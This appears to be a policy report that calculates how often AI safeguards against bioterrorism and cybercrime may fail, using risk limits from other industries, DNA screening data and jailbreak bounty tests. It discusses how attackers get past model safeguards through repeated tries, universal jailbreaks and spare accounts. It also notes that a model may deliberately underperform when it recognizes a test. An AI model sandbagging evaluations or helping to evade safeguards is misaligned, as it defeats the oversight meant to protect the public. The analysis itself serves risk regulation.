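### Which uncertainties matter most

Laboratory trials can narrow the range for only one of the six inputs. The table shows how wide Righetti's 90% ranges are for science graduates without the AI system, and evidence that could narrow them.

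| Input | High end divided by low end | Evidence that could narrow it |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | 100 | Police and intelligence records of foiled or abandoned plots |
| Deaths in an epidemic | 100 | Better estimates of the largest natural epidemics |
| Laboratory skill | 40 | Large randomised trials with current models |
| Practical obstacles | 7 | Authorised tests in which researchers play the attacker |
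| Number of people | 4 | Degree and wealth statistics from more countries |
| Chance of an epidemic | 4 | Very little that researchers could safely test |

Even if a trial measured laboratory skill perfectly, the estimate of intent would be uncertain by a factor of 100. Righetti expects this estimate to be harder to improve than the other inputs, though governments may have private information that would help. Intent can also change quickly, because terrorists copy one another and heavy news coverage of a new virus could inspire several attempts at once.

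The absence of past attacks is weak evidence about which end of the range is right. If the yearly chance without AI were 0.02%, the bottom of the range, the chance of going 30 years without an epidemic of this kind would be 99%. At the top of the range, 1.4%, it would still be 66%. Learning from experience would also be hard after a dangerous system became available. If the central estimate of 1.05% were correct, the chance of no epidemic in the first ten years would be 90%.

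## What leak rate would each limit allow?

If a future AI system adds 0.9 percentage points to the yearly chance of a deliberate epidemic, as Righetti estimates, a limit on each person's risk would allow about a third of that added risk to get past the safeguards. The Dutch line for chemical sites, extended to millions of deaths, would allow about one part in 60 trillion, and Hong Kong's rule would allow none. Most of this spread comes from the choice of limit and from how a regulator extends a limit meant for accidents with up to about a thousand deaths. Little of it comes from uncertainty about the size of the risk.

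### The formula

The frequency that a regulator permits and the AI-attributable frequency without safeguards both depend on the death toll N, so call them L(N) and A(N). A leak rate s meets the limit only if

s ≤ L(N) / A(N), for every N.

The allowed leak rate is the smallest value this quotient takes. On the logarithmic F-N graph, a leak rate of one in 1,000 lowers the whole AI-attributable curve by three powers of ten. The developer must lower the curve until no part of it is above the criterion line, so the allowed leak rate depends on the point where the unprotected curve is furthest above the line.

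The next table shows this calculation for the line 0.01/N, which is HSE's point for industrial sites extended at a slope of -1. The frequencies come from the curve fitted earlier to Righetti's range of 100,000 to 10 million deaths. HSE never extended its point to death tolls that large.

| Deaths (N) | Limit a year, 0.01/N | Added frequency a year without safeguards | Limit divided by added frequency |
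|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 in 1 million | 0.9% | 1 in 9,000 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 million | 0.86% | 1 in 86,000 |
| 1 million | 1 in 100 million | 0.45% | 1 in 450,000 |
| 3.2 million | 1 in 325 million | 0.18% | 1 in 580,000 |
| 10 million | 1 in 1 billion | 0.045% | 1 in 450,000 |
| 100 million | 1 in 10 billion | 0.00045% | 1 in 45,000 |

The allowed leak rate is one in 580,000, because the quotient is smallest at about 3.2 million deaths. A regulator who checked only epidemics with 10,000 or more deaths would allow a rate 65 times as high.

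If the limit is on expected deaths, the allowed leak rate has to be calculated only once. The fitted curve averages about 2.7 million deaths per epidemic, so an unprotected model adds 0.009 × 2.7 million, or about 24,000 expected deaths a year. The allowed leak rate is the permitted number of expected deaths a year divided by 24,000.

Koessler and colleagues recommend using risk thresholds in a similar way. A company would first set the threshold, then model how harm could occur and work out which safety measures would keep the risk below it. The result would inform a decision but not settle it.

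### Leak rates under each limit

Each row below applies a limit from another industry to the AI-attributable risk of epidemics that could kill millions. The HSE point and the 1-in-100,000 limit have no slope here, so the same limit applies to an epidemic with a million deaths as to an accident just large enough to be covered.

| Limit | Allowed leak rate | About one in |
|---|---|---|
| Individual risk of 1 in a million a year, for 8 billion people | 0.33 | 3 |
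| HSE's point alone: 50 or more deaths, 1 in 5,000 a year | 0.022 | 45 |
| Flat limit of 1 in 100,000 a year (ANCOLD's for existing dams, ONR's target) | 0.0011 | 900 |
| US figure for a large release from a reactor, 1 in a million a year | 0.00011 | 9,000 |
| UK dangerous goods line, 0.1/N | 1.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 58,000 |
| HSE's point extended at slope -1, 0.01/N | 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 580,000 |
| NFPA 59A line for liquefied gas plants, 0.001/N | 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 5.8 million |
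| Reclamation's 0.001 expected deaths a year | 4.2 × 10⁻⁸ | 24 million |
| Dutch line, 0.001/N² | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 60 trillion |
| Hong Kong, no accident above 1,000 deaths | 0 | No leak allowed |

The limit on individual risk is so lenient because it averages the deaths over the world's population. A model with no safeguards would add about three in a million to the average person's yearly chance of death. That is three times what HSE regards as broadly acceptable, but only a thirtieth of HSE's ceiling for a member of the public, one in 10,000, so the model would be within that limit. The first American nuclear goal, which works out at five in 10 million, would allow a leak rate of about one in six.

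Applied worldwide, HSE's limit of one in a million comes to 8,000 expected deaths a year. This is eight million times Reclamation's limit of 0.001 expected deaths a year, even though one in a million sounds stricter.

The slopes of the limits explain most of the differences further down. The flat limit and the line 0.01/N both permit one event in 100,000 years at 1,000 deaths, but the line requires a leak rate 650 times lower because it keeps falling as deaths increase. The Dutch line is already 10,000 times stricter than 0.01/N at 1,000 deaths, where the Dutch regulator intended it to apply. Extending it to epidemics makes it roughly another 10,000 times stricter. It is tightest at 32 million deaths, which fewer than one in 100 epidemics on the fitted curve would reach.

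Hong Kong's cut-off makes the numerator of the formula zero, so the allowed leak rate is also zero. To meet it, a developer would need a model that cannot help with such an attack in any circumstances; even very effective barriers would not be enough.

If a line should continue at a slope of -1, as argued earlier, the relevant rows give leak rates from one in 58,000 to one in 5.8 million. HSE's point and ONR's target don't depend on extending a line, because they cover every event above a stated death toll. A limit on accidents with 50 or more deaths, for example, also covers those with a million. These two limits allow leak rates of one in 45 and one in 900. Both are generous readings, since regulators are unlikely to have chosen the same frequency for an accident that could kill millions.

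Treating the HSE figures as hard ceilings would also be stricter than HSE's own practice. Burnup and Smith, two safety consultants, note that HSE defines clear boundaries for individual risk but only gives guidance on societal risk. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covers major chemical sites, says current policy is not to enforce reductions in purely societal risks. Operators should make low-cost improvements voluntarily in the short term, and larger ones may have to wait until old plant is replaced. HSE is therefore firmest about individual risk, where its limits would be the least demanding for an AI developer.

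### The risk that exists without AI

All these leak rates assume that the limits apply only to AI-attributable risk. If the limits applied to total risk, even perfect safeguards could not meet most of them, because the yearly chance of an epidemic without the AI system is already 0.15%. That is 7.5 times the frequency at HSE's point and almost 100,000 times the frequency given by the line 0.01/N when it is extended to millions of deaths.

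The limit on individual risk is the exception. The existing danger causes about 4,000 expected deaths a year, half of the 8,000 allowed under a limit of one in a million. That leaves about 4,000 for AI, which would reduce the allowed leak rate from a third to a sixth.

The size of the overshoot is only weak evidence that the extended lines are unreasonable. HSE based its point on a risk that society had been prepared to tolerate around Canvey Island, and society apparently puts up with a far greater risk of deliberate epidemics. But the authorities at Canvey Island could tell operators to change their plants. No regulator has that power over bioterrorists, and few people have seen an estimate of how likely bioterrorism is, so their failure to object is a poor guide to what they would tolerate.

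A regulator could also set a limit relative to the existing risk, as the NRC did when it chose 0.1% of other accident deaths. If AI may add no more than 0.1% to the existing chance of a deliberate epidemic, the allowed leak rate is

0.001 × 0.15 / 0.9 ≈ 0.00017, or one in 6,000.

With 1%, the figure that the nuclear industry preferred for its own goals, it would be one in 600.

With this approach, the allowed leak rate doesn't depend on how many people want to start an epidemic, which is the weakest part of Righetti's estimate. If there were ten times as many such people, the frequencies with and without AI would both be about ten times higher. At the 0.1% level, the median estimates of Righetti's 11 reviewers give a similar allowed rate, one in 5,000. The six experts among them expected AI to make less difference, so their medians give a higher rate, one in 2,000.

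A relative limit has the disadvantage that it loosens as the existing risk rises. If terrorists became more interested in using viruses, AI developers would be allowed to cause more deaths. Koessler and colleagues' argument for measuring increases in absolute terms applies here, so a relative limit would be safest alongside an absolute one.

### How much the risk estimate matters

Righetti gives a range of 0.1 to 10 percentage points for the risk that the AI system would add. The allowed leak rate is inversely proportional to this number, so the low end multiplies every allowed rate by nine and the high end divides it by 11. The last column below uses the central estimate of 0.9 points but splits the allowance equally among ten models, assuming each would add that much risk by itself.

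| Limit | 0.1 points added | 0.9 points added | 10 points added | Ten models, 0.9 points each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual risk of 1 in a million | No barriers needed | 1 in 3 | 1 in 33 | 1 in 30 |
| HSE's point alone | 1 in 5 | 1 in 45 | 1 in 500 | 1 in 450 |
| Flat limit of 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 900 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 9,000 |
| Large release, 1 in a million | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 9,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 90,000 |
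| 0.01/N | 1 in 65,000 | 1 in 580,000 | 1 in 6.5 million | 1 in 5.8 million |
| 0.001 expected deaths | 1 in 2.7 million | 1 in 24 million | 1 in 270 million | 1 in 240 million |
| Dutch line, 0.001/N² | 1 in 7 trillion | 1 in 60 trillion | 1 in 700 trillion | 1 in 600 trillion |
| Hong Kong | None | None | None | None |

The leak rate each limit allows changes by a factor of 100 across Righetti's range. It changes by a factor of 13,000 between using HSE's point alone and extending that point at a slope of -1. Better forecasts would help a regulator who had already picked a limit, but would not settle which limit to pick.

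A developer that persuades the regulator that its model adds 0.1 points instead of 10 may use barriers that leak 100 times as much, which is still worth a lot of money. One argument against risk thresholds, listed by Koessler and colleagues, is that thresholds may give companies an incentive to produce artificially low estimates. This is a good reason for someone other than the developer to estimate A(N).

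The method of averaging the estimates matters less. Righetti's headline figure of 12,000 added deaths a year, which is the difference between two medians, would raise the allowed leak rate under the individual limit from a third to two-thirds. Using averages throughout gives 50,000 added deaths a year, which would instead lower the allowed rate to about a sixth.

Very large epidemics can matter more, depending on the limit's slope. For a system that also helps discover new viruses, Righetti's range of deaths runs from 100,000 to 100 million, and the added yearly chance is 1.15 percentage points. A lognormal curve through the ends of that range has an average of 29 million deaths, well above Righetti's own 10 million, so it probably exaggerates the tail. Under the flat limit, the allowed leak rate hardly changes. Under the 0.01/N limit, it falls tenfold, to about one in 5.8 million. Under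 the Dutch formula, which has a slope of -2, the tightest point moves to 13 billion deaths, more than the world's population, so a slope that steep can make the allowed rate depend on a part of the curve that nobody knows anything about.

The column for ten models shows a strict case. If the models are interchangeable and together add 0.9 points, the leak rate each can be allowed depends on whether their barriers fail in the same circumstances. Suppose each model would let a determined attacker through 2.2% of the time, and the attacker can try all ten. If any trick that works on one model works on all of them, his chance is still 2.2%. If the barriers fail independently, his chance is 1 − 0.978¹⁰, or about 20%, so each model would need to leak roughly a tenth as much to keep the total at 2.2%. Real models probably fall between these cases.

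### A published calculation for cybercrime

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) calculated an allowance of this kind for cybercrime. Its aim was a common minimum standard for AI companies, whose own definitions of dangerous capability differ too much for outsiders to compare easily. It found that, for a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, safeguards would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of what public access allows to keep the added harm below $1 billion a year.

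They start with an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year without AI. They divide this among ten types of attack, from password theft to the disruption of national infrastructure. For each type, they multiply the number of attempts per year by the chance of success and the average loss. For example, 80 million attempts to steal passwords, with a 10% success rate and a loss of $10,000 per success, cost $80 billion.

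They then estimate the extra attempts that AI makes possible and how often these succeed. For password theft, they assume 20% more attempts and a 12% success rate, which adds $19.2 billion. For ransomware attacks on large companies, in which criminals lock a firm's computers and demand payment, they assume 10% more attempts and a success rate of 60%. The 60% comes from a test in which Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network in six of ten trials. Across all ten types, AI adds $67.9 billion a year, and

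$1 billion / $67.9 billion ≈ 1.5%.

For a benchmark of $500 million, the answer is 0.74%.

The model also compares ways of releasing the same AI system. Each has an assumed exposure, which combines who can get access, how much of the system's ability they can use, how fast they can use it and how often the developer fails to notice misuse.

| Who can use the model | Assumed exposure, relative to public access | AI-added harm a year |
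|---|---|---|
| Anyone, with downloadable weights | 200% | $136 billion |
| Anyone, through the developer's service | 100% | $68 billion |
| Anyone, with safety filters | 45% to 60% | $39 billion |
| Vetted customers only | 0.1% to 9% | $0.32 billion |
| The developer's own staff | Close to zero | Less than $0.01 billion |

The figure for vetted customers is a range because attackers differ in skill. A petty criminal would rarely pass an identity check, but a government's hackers could pose as a legitimate firm. The 1.5% is close to a leak rate, but it is measured against public access, which already gives the developer some control. Measured against downloadable weights, the same $1 billion would allow only 0.74%.

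Anterola and colleagues took the $1 billion from California's SB 53, which uses it to define a catastrophe caused by a single incident, but they compare it with the total from a year of incidents. They acknowledge this mismatch, which is large. About 73% of the added harm comes from high-volume crime such as password theft and email fraud, and their inputs imply that AI would add attacks costing $3 billion or more only about once in 380 years. The 1.5% therefore limits the total cost of crime, much as Reclamation's guideline limits total expected deaths, and provides very little information about catastrophes.

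They admit several other weaknesses:

- The $500 billion has a 90% range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Across that range, the allowed exposure runs from 7.4% down to 0.74%.
- They chose the figures for the ten types of attack so that the total would come to $500 billion, so the large share for petty crime is an assumption and not a finding.
- No measurements support the exposure figures for different kinds of release, including those for vetted customers.
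- They leave out the help that AI gives to defenders. If it prevented three-quarters of the added harm from high-volume crime, the total would fall to $30.7 billion, which would allow an exposure of 3.3%.
- Multiplying estimates for each stage of a ransomware attack gives an 8.4% chance of success, about a seventh of the 60% from the simulated network.

The last discrepancy matters less than it might seem. Using 8.4% for the attacks on large companies lowers the total to about $52 billion and raises the allowed exposure only to 1.9%. The model's most alarming ability therefore barely affects the result. A system that never completed the simulated attack would still add $49.9 billion, and its exposure would still have to be cut to 2%.

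Anterola and colleagues therefore call the percentages targets for auditors to test, and are confident only that open public access exceeds $1 billion. They propose requiring stronger safeguards if a model can complete the simulated attack even once within a fixed computing budget and a number of trials chosen in advance, regardless of the dollar figures.

The $1 billion benchmark is much more lenient than most of the safety limits. Righetti values a life at about $8.75 million, so $1 billion equals 114 deaths. A limit of 114 expected deaths a year would allow a leak rate of about 0.5%, or one in 210, for the epidemic risk. This is stricter than HSE's point alone but looser than the flat limit. Reclamation's limit for a dam is less than a hundred-thousandth of those 114 expected deaths a year.

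### Why the same method gave no biological limit

Anterola and colleagues tried to apply their method to biological weapons and decided that the evidence could not support a numerical estimate. They argue that nobody can observe the number of attempts, the chance of success or the resulting deaths, because sophisticated biological attacks have essentially not occurred. Experts can make careful guesses, but there are no outcomes to check them against, as there are for cybercrime, where records of breaches and losses can show that an estimate is wrong.

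No test serves the purpose of the simulated network either. Such a test would have to be one that current models have not mastered, that researchers across several companies have validated, and that covers an attack from planning to release. Written tests of planning knowledge no longer distinguish between models. Tests of practical virology still do, but they cover only part of the process. Anthropic's trials with human participants come closest to covering all of it, but other researchers cannot replicate them.

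Those trials also show how hard it would be to set a trigger. Anthropic's warning level was a doubling of participants' scores. Claude Opus 4 raised the scores by a factor of 1.82 and Opus 4.5 by 1.97, but Anthropic then judged Opus 4.6 to be slightly less helpful than its predecessor. The samples were small and the results had no confidence intervals, so the differences may be noise. A model may also perform worse on purpose if it recognizes that it is being tested.

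The structure of an attack adds to the difficulty. If an attacker must complete several stages, the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage, so one very hard stage keeps it low however much AI helps with the others. But some stages can be completed in more than one way. If two independent routes each work 10% of the time, an attacker who can try both succeeds 19% of the time, so a calculation that includes only one route underestimates the risk. Experts disagree about how many real alternatives there are. Anterola and colleagues also point to AI tools for laboratory work as a sign that the hard stages may become easier.

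Under the proposed biological trigger, experts would estimate, with ranges, how much a model helps attackers at each stage, and a simulation would combine their estimates. Companies would have to strengthen their safeguards if the overall chance of a successful attack rose by more than a set factor, such as two, at the 90th percentile of the simulations, and most of the model's help came at the stages that now hold attackers back. Nobody has yet published the estimates this would require.

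Righetti estimated attempts, success and deaths using the kind of expert judgement that Anterola and colleagues say cannot be validated. They disagree largely because Righetti wanted to inform decisions that someone has to make anyway, while Anterola and colleagues wanted a threshold that an outside auditor could verify. Leak rates based on Righetti's numbers are good enough for comparing limits that differ by factors of thousands, but far too uncertain to show whether a company has missed its target by a factor of two.

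## How far can controls outside the model relax the target?

A good downstream control stops attackers whether or not an AI model helped them. If better controls stopped nine in ten of the attacks that would succeed today, the AI-attributable risk would fall tenfold, and a fixed limit would allow ten times the leak rate. HSE's point for industrial sites, for example, would allow a leak rate of about one in 4.5 instead of one in 45. Chemical engineers have rules for when a plant may take credit for this kind of risk reduction, and today's downstream controls would qualify for little credit.

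### How a chemical plant earns credit for a safeguard

Layers of protection analysis, which the chemical industry developed in the 1990s, follows one cause to one consequence. The analyst estimates how often the cause occurs, then multiplies that frequency by each safeguard's probability of failure on demand, the chance that it doesn't work when needed.

Suppose a reactor's cooling fails once in ten years. The operator misses the alarm one time in ten, and the relief valve sticks one time in 100. The reactor then bursts with a frequency of

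1/10 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1/10,000 a year.

If the limit is one in a million, the plant needs another layer, such as an automatic shutdown system, that fails at most once in every 100 demands.

IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, sorts them into four safety integrity levels (SILs). The last column of the table below shows where the leak rates calculated earlier would fall. Those rates come from applying accident limits to epidemics that could kill millions, although most of these limits were meant for much smaller events.

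| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Allowed leak rate in this band |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | HSE's point alone, 1 in 45 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | Flat limit of 1 in 100,000 a year, 1 in 900 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | US large-release figure, 1 in 9,000 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | UK dangerous goods line, 1 in 58,000 |
| No level | Below 1 in 100,000 | HSE's point extended at slope -1, 1 in 580,000 |

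SIL 4 is the highest level in the standard, so a plant that needs a larger risk reduction has to add a different kind of safeguard or change its design.

An analyst can count a safeguard as a layer only if it could stop the accident by itself and someone can check that it works. It must also be independent of the other layers and of whatever started the accident. An alarm and a shutdown system that rely on the same sensor therefore count as one layer.

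For an AI-enabled epidemic, the chain would be the model's own barriers, the screening of DNA orders, detection by the police, and the response to an outbreak.

### How often DNA screening fails

A DNA synthesis company that screens its orders compares each one with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins, checks the customer, and decides whether to ship. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the practice to 2002, when scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis. Private organizations developed screening software for voluntary use a few years later.

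*Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) tested whether biosecurity screening software would recognize harmful proteins that AI had redesigned. Thousands went undetected. One of the researchers, who works on a screening tool, told The Tech (2025) that the tool caught almost none of 10,000 versions of one toxin. After the team worked with the software's suppliers on updates, the tools caught 97% of the most dangerous sequences, according to GlobalSpec.

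The remaining 3% does not measure an attacker's chance of getting through. It could overstate that chance because the sequences were computer predictions and some of the proteins might not work, and because the study tested individual proteins, whereas an epidemic requires a whole virus. On the other hand, the test did not cover companies that do not screen.

The result from before the update matters more for a risk limit, because a tool that had seemed to work was nearly useless against one kind of design, and nobody can be sure that this was the last such gap. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 10% chance of another gap that lets everything through, and that screening otherwise misses 3%. The average failure rate is then 0.9 × 3% + 0.1 × 100%, or about 13%, which is too high to meet even SIL 1.

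Coverage is a bigger problem. ARI (2026), a campaign group, reports tests in which several American companies shipped fragments of dangerous viruses without asking the buyer any questions. Monrad and colleagues (2026) work at Sentinel Bio, which runs a programme to improve DNA security. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* sets out their goals for 2030: more than 80% of companies should screen, and 90% should correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Present figures could be much lower.

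Suppose 80% of DNA synthesis companies screen orders and 90% of those recognize a dangerous one. A buyer who picks a company at random then has a 28% chance of receiving the DNA. If he can try three companies without consequences, his chance rises to 63%. If the first refusal leads to his arrest, it stays at 28%. Reporting suspicious orders can therefore matter as much as better software.

### What the law requires in late 2026

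Gammack, an industry insider, writes in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that screening is "largely an honor system" and that a company that skips it may win the order. The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists* reported that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter in June 2026 asking Congress to make screening compulsory.

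The White House issued a national policy on November 5, which takes full effect in October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out the main requirements:

- Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research must buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from certified suppliers.
- Those suppliers must use screening software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. They must also check their customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years.
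- A violation can cost a researcher federal funding immediately and for up to five years.

The policy does not cover people who pay with their own money, as most of Righetti's lone attackers would. A supplier that serves both covered and uncovered customers may screen everyone, but it is not required to. The policy also leaves out benchtop machines already in use, as 王 (2026) notes in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, an account of reporting by *Science*.

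Two bills in Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, would extend mandatory screening beyond federally funded buyers, but neither had become law by mid-November. S. 3741, the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act*, calls screening a "stopgap" while the government works out a broader system.

American law also has limited reach. China has about 34% of the world's DNA synthesis providers, according to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*. But Hopkins (2026) argues in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that foreign companies may adopt screening to sell to American customers. That would happen only if the American rules covered enough of the market to make screening worthwhile.

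### Police and outbreak response

Righetti cites studies in which 21% to 26% of lone terrorists revealed specific plans beforehand. If the police caught all of these people and nobody else, they would still miss about three in four lone terrorists. He also cites an American study in which lone attackers went an average of 1,900 days between their first preparations and their arrest, and 80% went more than a year.

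Illegal laboratories have also been hard to find. Officials discovered one in Reedley, California, because of a building violation, without knowing that anyone was doing biology there. Homeland Security News Wire's *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology* describes the American record of intercepting biological material as "defined more by luck than by design". Luck can stop an attack, but a regulator would not count it as a layer of protection because it cannot be tested.

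Outbreak response usually reduces the number of deaths rather than the number of attacks, so its value depends on the slope of the limit. If better vaccines and hospitals cut the death toll of every epidemic tenfold, the allowed leak rate would rise tenfold under a line with a slope of -1 and a hundredfold under a line with a slope of -2. Under ONR's target, which treats all accidents with 100 or more deaths alike, the allowed rate would hardly change, because an epidemic that kills 100,000 people instead of a million still counts as one event.

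### When one cause defeats every layer

Multiplying failure probabilities is safe only if the failures are independent. If they are, three layers that each fail once in 100 demands will all fail together once in a million. But suppose 1% of each layer's failures have a cause that defeats all three, which engineers call common-cause failure. That cause would defeat all three layers once in 10,000 demands (0.01 × 0.01), a hundred times as often as if the failures were independent.

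The next table shows how shared causes of failure limit the value of adding layers. In the table, each layer fails once in 100 demands, and shared causes defeat every layer at once.

| Number of layers | Independent failures | 1% of failures shared | 10% of failures shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 925 |
| 3 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 9,900 | 1 in 1,000 |
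| 4 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

With 1% shared, a fourth layer adds almost nothing. The designers would do better to look for what the layers have in common.

Attackers' abilities can have the same effect even when the layers share no flaw. People who have managed the laboratory work are more likely than others to get past the police, as Righetti's estimate assumes.

Suppose one attacker in 100 is skilled enough to beat any layer half the time, while each of the other 99 beats a layer about 0.5% of the time. Each layer still fails about once in 100 attempts when tested on all 100 attackers. But about half of those who get past the first layer are skilled, so the second layer fails about 25% of the time against them. All three layers fail together about once in 800 attempts, rather than once in a million.

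A failure of the model's barriers could also make later controls more likely to fail, because the future system Righetti describes would help users plan an attack as well as do the laboratory work. Monrad and colleagues warn that AI agents may already have made many current screening protocols inadequate unless they are updated further.

Common standards have a similar drawback. Under the new American policy, NIST will maintain the list of dangerous sequences and the algorithm that determines what belongs on it. This should greatly improve screening at the weakest suppliers, but an omission from the list could affect all suppliers at once. NIST also plans to test screening tools and suppliers with simulated attacks, which should help it find such omissions. Its duties under the policy depend on funding.

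### Counting each control only once

Righetti's estimate already includes most of the downstream controls. His third input, the share of capable people who would overcome practical obstacles, covers DNA screening, setting up a laboratory, avoiding the police and releasing the virus. A regulator who started from his 0.9 percentage points and multiplied by this share again, to allow for screening and the police, would understate the risk from novices by a factor of at least three.

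Only improvements on today's controls should relax the target. In one check on this input, Righetti assumes that each of the four obstacles stops 30% of people, which leaves 24% (0.7⁴). If better screening stopped 90% instead, the share who got past it would fall from 70% to 10%. That would cut the risk sevenfold rather than tenfold, and the flat limit would allow a leak rate of about one in 130 instead of one in 900.

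The same caution applies to outbreak response. Righetti based his death tolls on natural epidemics, so they already reflect the efforts of doctors and governments to fight those epidemics. Outbreak response can relax the target only to the extent that it would be better than the historical response.

If the limit is a percentage of the existing risk, better screening does not change the allowed leak rate, because it reduces the risk with and without AI in the same proportion.

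### Could downstream controls replace the model's barriers?

There is a good case for putting most of the effort downstream. DNA screening works against an attacker whichever model he uses, including a foreign one he has downloaded and stripped of its safeguards. It also reduces the risk that exists without AI, which no developer can do. ChinaTalk adds that screening places little burden on AI companies, since DNA suppliers do most of the work.

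The arithmetic shows how good screening would have to be before a developer could do without barriers. Starting from the 70% who get past screening in Righetti's check, it would have to fail no more often than this:

| Limit, applied to epidemics | Highest failure rate for screening, with no model barriers |
|---|---|
| HSE's point alone | 1 in 64 |
| Flat limit of 1 in 100,000 a year | 1 in 1,300 |
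| HSE's point extended at slope -1 | 1 in 830,000 |

The first figure is within the SIL 1 range, so the claim isn't absurd for the most lenient of these limits. But the failure rate would have to hold across every supplier in the world, and meeting the 2030 goals would leave it at 28%.

Screening also cannot stop someone who never places an order. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University, whom 王 quotes, is concerned that the American policy leaves open other routes to a dangerous pathogen. If 5% of attackers used such a route, even perfect screening would reduce the risk only about 14-fold, short of the 45-fold reduction needed to meet HSE's point. More attackers would probably take these routes as screening improved.

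Strong downstream controls could in principle make model barriers unnecessary, but that principle is a poor guide for now. DNA screening also does nothing to prevent non-biological misuse, such as a cyberattack on a hospital, so it could justify removing model barriers only for biology.

### Do extreme events require both?

A single control that stopped 99.9% of attackers, including skilled ones, would reduce the risk a thousandfold, which would be enough to meet the flat limit. The opposite claim is that no single safeguard can be good enough when millions of lives are at stake, so society needs both barriers in the model and controls outside it. ChinaTalk notes that a system can work 99.9% of the time and still fail catastrophically if one competent attacker finds the gap. This is a fair warning, because an average can hide a weakness against skilled attackers.

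The claim is more convincing for the stricter limits. Two independent layers could together reach one in 580,000 if the model's barriers leaked one part in 760 and better downstream controls cut today's risk by a factor of 760. Each layer would then be within SIL 2, whereas a single layer would have to do better than SIL 4.

But if the two layers shared 1% of their failures, they would fail together once in 67,000 attempts, almost nine times too often. To meet the target, each layer could then fail at most once in 5,900 attempts, which is SIL 3. The target is therefore less extreme with both kinds of control, but still not easy to meet.

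The argument also does not show that one of the layers has to be in the model. Two downstream controls could be enough if they failed for different reasons, as DNA screening and a stockpile of vaccines probably would. The case for including the model is that its barriers act before an attacker has ordered anything. They also respond to what he asks rather than to a DNA sequence, so a flaw in a sequence database would not affect them. A second filter on the same model would be a worse choice, because wording that gets past one filter may well get past the other.

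Every extra layer of control also delays some legitimate scientists, and companies may take less care if they expect someone else to catch their mistakes. A regulator can reduce the second problem by setting a target for each company and testing each company separately.

Credit for downstream controls would also need regular review. Monrad and colleagues, who are among the strongest supporters of DNA screening, say that it could become less robust than they had hoped and that they might then give it lower priority. If screening weakened, a company that runs its model on its own servers could strengthen its barriers, but one that had already released the weights could not, so it should get less credit for screening from the start.

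## Do present safeguards meet such targets, and could anyone show it?

The best-defended AI models may already meet the most lenient target, a leak rate of about one in three, which follows from HSE's one-in-a-million figure for individual risk. No published test shows that any model meets the next target, a rate of one in 45, which follows from HSE's point for industrial sites. Nobody could demonstrate a rate of one in 580,000 by testing alone. All these targets apply accident limits to epidemics that could kill millions, but regulators set most of those limits for accidents that kill up to about a thousand people.

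### Requests, attackers and risk

Developers usually publish a rate per request, the share of harmful requests that a model answers, but a risk limit applies to the leak rate. To convert one to the other, a regulator needs the rate per attacker, which is the share of determined attackers who eventually get enough help to carry out their plans.

A low rate per request can produce a high rate per attacker. Suppose a harmful request succeeds one time in 1,000 and every try is independent. The chance that an attacker gets at least one answer in 1,000 tries is

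1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

After 100 tries it is about 10%, and after 5,000 it is over 99%.

Real tries are not independent, which can help attackers or defenders. If one attacker in 1,000 knows wording that works and the rest never find any, only 0.1% of them will succeed even after 1,000 tries each. But attackers also learn from refusals, and one who succeeds can tell the others how. Bans also cut the number of tries. If 5% of failed tries lead to a ban, an attacker has only a 2% chance of getting an answer before he loses his account. With ten accounts, his chance rises to 18%.

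Someone developing a biological weapon would also probably need repeated help with problems at several steps, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for the company's flagship model. If they need 50 answers and each takes 1,000 tries on average, they would need about 50,000 tries. But they can avoid most of this work with a universal jailbreak, a method of getting past a model's safeguards that works on most harmful requests in a field. Testers therefore concentrate on finding them.

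Even the rate per attacker can differ from the leak rate. If 10% of attackers get past the safeguards, and they are three times as likely as the others to succeed in the laboratory, the leak rate is 30/(30 + 90), or 25%.

### What recent tests found

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes one classifier that checks what users ask and another that checks what the model answers. Anthropic trained both on artificial examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. The system required 23% more computing and refused 0.38% of ordinary traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's improved versions, which judge each answer together with the question. The final version checks the model's internal activity on all traffic, which takes very little computing, and sends about 5.5% of that traffic to a stronger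 classifier. It refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic.

Anthropic offered testers rewards for getting detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it met at least half as many grading criteria as one from an unprotected model. A "high-risk vulnerability" was an attack that obtained such answers to at least six of the eight.

| Safeguards | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts per vulnerability | Attacks that answered all eight questions |
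|---|---|---|---|---|
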